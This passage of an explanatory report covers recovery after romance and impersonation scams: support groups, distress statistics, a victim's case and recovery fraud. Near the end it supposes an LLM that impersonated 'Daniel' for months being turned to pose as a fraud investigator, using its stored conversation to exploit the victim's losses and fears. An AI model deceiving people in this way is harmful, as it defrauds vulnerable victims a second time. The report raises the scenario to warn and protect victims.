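Peer groups address the grief that coaching leaves out. Members have usually lost the same kind of partner, so nobody needs to explain their grief. However, Lawrence works for the charity that runs the groups, and the survey covered people who had taken part in one, so the 67 respondents may not include anyone who found the first session unbearable and left. Even a good group may not be enough to end the relationship, since Jean Booth kept sending money to Donnie after joining one. A charity with a waiting list could test its groups cheaply by randomly choosing who starts first,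 then comparing depression and continued contact with the scammer between members and those still waiting.

Balcombe proposes another kind of help, a human-like AI companion for people recovering from trauma. It would be available at any hour, unlike a support group. But for a victim of an AI persona, it would closely resemble what hurt them, and they could come to depend on it in the same way. It would at least have to disclose that it is software, and someone should test it with victims before recommending it.

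Most victims never reach any of these services. When police advised older crime victims to see their doctor, fewer than 13% did so, and fewer than a third of those were offered treatment, according to a finding that Panca and colleagues cite. On those figures, fewer than five in 100 of the victims advised to see a doctor were offered treatment.

### How long recovery takes

The CBT trial is more informative about recovery without treatment. Police screened 4,255 older victims of all kinds of crime, and 35% were distressed. Of the 877 distressed victims researchers contacted again three months after the crime, 49% were still distressed. If the other distressed victims were similar, about one older victim in six has symptoms that last at least three months.

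Those who remain distressed at that point tend to improve slowly. In the group that received only usual care, the average depression score fell from 23 (moderate) at three months to about 18 (mild) at nine months. Only 40 of the 66 people were still answering by then, and those who dropped out may have fared differently.

No comparable figures exist for victims of a long impersonation, but Balcombe's study of investors gives some idea of how unevenly people can recover from a fraud that involved months of contact. Some were still taking antidepressants or similar medication one to two years after a large loss. Others had withdrawn from friends in that time, and one relationship had ended. Most never saw a doctor about their mental health.

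The case of Rose Stein, a 75-year-old woman in the Los Angeles area, is closer to AI impersonation. AARP's *Many Victims Struggle With Mental Health in Scams' Aftermath* describes how someone posing as a television journalist she admired took about $70,000 from her in four months. She lost more than 20 pounds, could not sleep, became suicidal and drove herself to a hospital. The psychiatrist there told her that she had been scammed and that healing would start with telling her friends and family, which she thought she could never do.

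A few days later she told a close friend the whole story, and then her son, who was kind about it. For a while she still woke up screaming and had panic attacks. Several months later, she was taking an interest in things again and thought she was much better. She still watches the real journalist. "I've separated him from the scammer," she says. Her case suggests that a victim can regain their earlier feelings about the person impersonated, although watching a television presenter is much easier than hearing a grandson's voice on the phone.

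Stein reached a psychiatrist at her worst moment, and the people she told were sympathetic. Many of Whitty and Buchanan's participants had neither advantage. Victims who already feel a little better, or who have kinder families, are more likely to tell people, so better recovery among those who do would not by itself show that telling people heals. An unsupportive listener can leave a victim worse off, so if the family has also lost money, it may be wise to start with a counsellor or a support group.

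Continued contact with the scammer probably delays recovery more than anything else. New messages revive the victim's hope that the relationship was real, and any further payments add to the loss. AARP advises relatives to help victims block the scammer and then to keep inviting them out, as they would after a death.

### Fraudsters who come back

A victim's details are valuable to other criminals. Alan Castel, a psychologist who studies scams, told AARP that scammers sell their contact lists, and that anyone who stays on the phone for more than five minutes can end up on one. Victims often seem to be defrauded again, as the unwarned victims in the mail fraud trial were.

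*Recovery fraud*, a false offer to get the lost money back for a fee, is aimed at people who know they have been cheated. The fake police officer in Whitty and Buchanan's interviews was an example. Details of the original loss make the offer convincing, and the caller may have them because he belongs to the group that committed the first fraud or bought its records. He also offers hope, which honest officials often can't. These fraudsters look for victims wherever victims ask for help. Chanenson and colleagues had to take special care with posts that mentioned recovery services, to keep scammers out of their study.

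AI makes recovery fraud easier to run. An LLM that posed as Daniel for six months already has the whole conversation on file, and the operators could instruct it to write to Ruth the next morning as a sympathetic fraud investigator. The file would show how much she had lost, which payment she regretted most and that she was afraid to tell her daughter. Refund schemes could make the story more believable, because a British victim has good reason to expect an offer of her money back.

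Someone who has just lost her savings shouldn't have to judge how genuine a caller offering to recover them sounds. She can ignore anyone who contacts her first and ring her own bank on the number printed on her card. In Britain, she can claim a refund from the bank without paying anyone in advance. Banks and police could give this advice when a victim first reports a fraud, because the next caller may already have her number.
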